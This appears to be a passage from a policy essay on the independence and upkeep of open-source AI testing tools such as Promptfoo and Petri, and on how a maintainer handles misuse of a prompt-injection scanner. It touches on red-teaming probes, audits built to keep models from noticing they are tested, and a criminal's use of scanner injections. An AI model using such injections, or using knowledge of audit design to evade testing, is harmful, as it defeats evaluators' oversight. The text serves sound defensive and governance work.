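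Promptfoo announced on 16 March that it had joined OpenAI, and development has evidently continued. The project's repository had a total of 8,187 commits in April, and a user's copy had 8,699 in August, although the copy's owner may have added a few of those. The licence was still MIT in November. None of this shows whether the promise about other providers has been kept. A better test would be to compare how many days Promptfoo takes to support a new OpenAI model with how many it takes to support one from Anthropic or Google.

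Anthropic gave Petri away so that the industry would see the tool's results as "neutral and credible". Anthropic says Petri had been part of its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the company had been testing its models with a tool it owned. Version 3.0, released at the time of the transfer, lets users modify the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use, which makes the model less likely to notice the test.

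There are some signs that Meridian Labs maintains Petri for everyone. It lists a fix in version 3.0.5 for a bug that had made Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok reject some of Petri's simulated tools. But Anthropic also compared models from several developers when it ran the project, as in *Petri 2.0* (2026), so the fix may not reflect a change of policy. Outside researchers have also adapted the tool freely. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switched off the auditor's ability to go back in a conversation, because that ability complicated the measurements.

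### Whether Promptfoo's users could leave

OpenAI can't withdraw the MIT licence from versions it has already published, so anyone may start a fork, a separate version of the project with its own maintainers. OpenAI could publish later versions on stricter terms, or it could keep the free tool as it is and put its best new work into Frontier. The second seems more likely because it wouldn't break any promise.

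Promptfoo already divided its work this way before the sale. Sacra, an investment research firm that covers private companies, describes a free tool that runs on the user's own machine and a business built around it. Features can also move into open source. In early March, Promptfoo released ModelAudit, a scanner that checks model files for dangerous code, under the MIT licence. The release came at about the time of the sale, so it is little evidence of OpenAI's plans.

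Security companies have bought other firms that test AI, including Robust Intelligence (Cisco, 2024) and Protect AI (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). Users of those firms' tools face the same risk of features moving into paid products. OpenAI has a further conflict of interest, because a new Promptfoo probe can embarrass it by exposing a flaw in one of its own models.

Nessus, a network vulnerability scanner, is an encouraging precedent for a fork. Its owner, Tenable, made version 3 proprietary in 2005. Some users continued the last open version as OpenVAS, which the German company Greenbone has developed for many years. A fork may not last without such a company behind it.

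Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for the Inspect framework, gives an idea of what maintenance costs. Arcadia Impact, which maintains it under contract with the UK AI Security Institute, asked in 2025 for funding to expand from 1.5 full-time staff to 3. The institute's budget was tight, and capacity fell to 1.2. Arcadia then estimated that it had at most two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes promptly. It put the cost of about three full-time staff at £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 a year. Donors covered the immediate gap of $50,000, but two of them wrote that a larger funder should take over.

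A fork of Promptfoo would probably need at least as much. The Next Web counts over 248 contributors, but many may have made only one or two changes. The most likely sponsor would be a company that OpenAI had treated badly, for example by dropping Promptfoo's support for its models. Teams at Anthropic and Google use Promptfoo, according to its website. But if either company paid for the fork, a model developer would again control the tool.

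Users are less likely to fork a tool that is gradually neglected than one whose licence suddenly changes, because there is no single point when leaving becomes clearly worth the effort. A company that relies on Promptfoo should therefore keep its own tests in files that other tools can read.

### How independent Meridian Labs is

Tech Jack Solutions' *Open Source AI News* asks who funds Meridian Labs, who sits on its board, and whether Anthropic keeps any informal influence over Petri. Anthropic did not address these questions when it announced the transfer. Until Meridian answers them, a cautious user should treat it as separate from Anthropic but not proven independent.

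Meridian's best-documented partner is the British government. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute worked closely with Meridian to build Scout, which searches records of AI conversations for problems. Anthropic also lists Inspect among Meridian's tools, but Inspect's package page names AISI as the author. A government partner has no model to sell, but Arcadia's experience suggests that such a partner's budget can shrink.

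Funding is a common problem for organisations that test AI models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the companies' recent promises to admit outside evaluators left open who would pay them. AVERI, an auditing institute founded in January, accepts free use of models from leading developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), though a developer can still withdraw that free use.

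Money from other sources can cause disputes too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to the effective altruism movement. Meridian could at least follow the research group Epoch AI, which lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that one donor, Coefficient Giving, gave over $22 million in October 2026, so readers can consider that when they judge the group's work.

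Petri's users also depend on AI developers for models, because each test needs an auditor and a judge as well as a target, but they can choose among suppliers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, and *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for both. Anyone comparing Claude with GPT should use judges from at least two developers, in case a judge gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

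Petri can also run without the laboratories' hosted models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) ran Petri 2.0 entirely on local models, and Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour almost perfectly separated safe models from models whose refusals had been removed. That difference is large and easy to notice, though, and a weak auditor will probably miss subtler faults, so Meridian can't stop depending on the laboratories altogether.

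Results from a neutral tool aren't always neutral. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) notes that Anthropic used selected internal sessions with its programming assistant as starting points for audits of Mythos 5. Real sessions make a test more realistic, but outsiders without them can't repeat the test, regardless of who maintains the software.

### Rules for running the project

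A maintainer can reduce these problems by setting rules before a dispute arises, starting with published criteria for accepting probes. The criteria might require evidence that the attack works, a check that the judge scores it correctly, and proof that the affected developer has been told. They might also limit the harm a public probe may cause. If a contributor to Promptfoo submits a probe that succeeds mainly against OpenAI's models and OpenAI's staff reject it, published criteria let other people see whether the rejection was justified. The criteria should include a deadline for a decision, since a six-month delay would protect the model as well as a rejection would.

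Reviewers should also declare their employers, funders and any free access to models they receive. Anyone with a stake in a decision should leave it to others. The project should not exclude everyone with a stake, because a model developer's staff often understand the model's weaknesses best.

More than one organisation should hold release rights. The package's release record shows that Meridian published Petri 3.0.9 from its own GitHub account. If only Meridian can publish, a funding crisis there could stop repairs for everyone. But if three organisations can each publish alone, an attacker needs to break into only one of them. The project can avoid this by requiring two of the three to approve each release. It could also name deputies so that one person's absence doesn't delay urgent security repairs.

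The project needs a succession plan that names who takes over the repository, package name, web address and signing keys if the maintainer leaves or dies. Tired maintainers are tempted to hand control to whoever offers help. In 2024, a contributor planted a back door in xz, a widely used compression tool, after spending about two years winning the trust of its overworked maintainer. A successor should therefore be someone whose identity other people can confirm, and should work on the project for some months before getting the power to publish alone.

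Such rules would be excessive for a hobbyist with a small scanner. She could get most of the benefit from a one-page policy and one trusted deputy.

### When somebody reports misuse

In the invented email scanner example, an email provider writes to the maintainer that a criminal has sent one of the scanner's 200 prompt injections to 3,000 of the provider's customers.

The maintainer first verifies the report. She compares the text with her library and with older public sources, because the criminal may have copied it from somewhere else. She asks whether the messages could be part of an authorised test, and has a second person check her conclusion. If the report includes the address of the attacker's server, she should not log in, since that could be a crime.

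Next, she should tell the people who can limit the damage. The email provider can warn its customers and delete the messages, the developers of the affected assistants can block the attack, and the company that hosts the attacker's server can shut it down. She should ask that company to preserve its records before shutting the server down, or investigators may never learn who else the attacker reached. If she can't identify the victims, a national computer emergency response team may be able to.

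The maintainer then publishes signs that help defenders recognise the tool. For a scanner, these include the text of its probes, their usual order, and any label it attaches to its requests. For an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, they are more often file names, commands and network traffic, as in CrowdStrike's lists for ARTEX. The maintainer knows these details better than any outside investigator and could publish most of them on the day of release. After an attack, she should give them privately to the affected companies first, because a criminal who reads them can alter his copy. Companies may also block honest testers' scans, so testers should tell the target's owner when to expect one.

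She doesn't need to decide what to do with the tool itself until then. She can change it, for instance by removing the injection or holding back similar ones until developers have repaired their assistants. She can freeze it, adding no new attacks but still fixing security flaws in the code. Or she can withdraw it. If the injection was already on several public websites, removing it would hardly hinder the criminal and would deprive defenders of a useful test. A change or a freeze is easier to justify if the library contains 20 related injections that still work and that nobody else has published.

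The maintainer should record the evidence, the options she rejected, who took part in the decision and what would make her reconsider. She should also use the incident to correct her earlier estimate of misuse. She can publish the record with the victims' names and any attack that still works removed.

### What withdrawal can achieve

ARTEX is the clearest case of a tool that attackers kept using after its author withdrew it. GitHub users had made 12,000 copies by then, or about 160 a day. An attacker needs only one copy, and there would probably have been hundreds even if the author had withdrawn ARTEX after a week.

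Withdrawing a tool can still hinder attackers somewhat, because they no longer get the author's improvements and beginners have to find a copy they can trust. Nobody can tell how many attacks ARTEX's withdrawal prevented, because nobody knows how many there would have been if the original had stayed online.

The effect is weaker if others want to carry on the work. The developers of PowerShell Empire, an open-source tool for controlling computers after a break-in, ended the project in 2019. By then criminals were using it too, and the developers said it had served its purpose of making defenders aware of such attacks. The security company BC Security soon took over development in a fork, so both defenders and attackers again had a maintained version.

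If a maintainer withdraws a tool by deleting its PyPI project, the name becomes available to others, and an attacker could register it and send malware to people who still install the tool by habit. The maintainer should therefore keep the name and post a notice there explaining the withdrawal. She should also keep a contact address open for security reports after taking the code down, because defenders who still run the last version need to hear about serious flaws in it.
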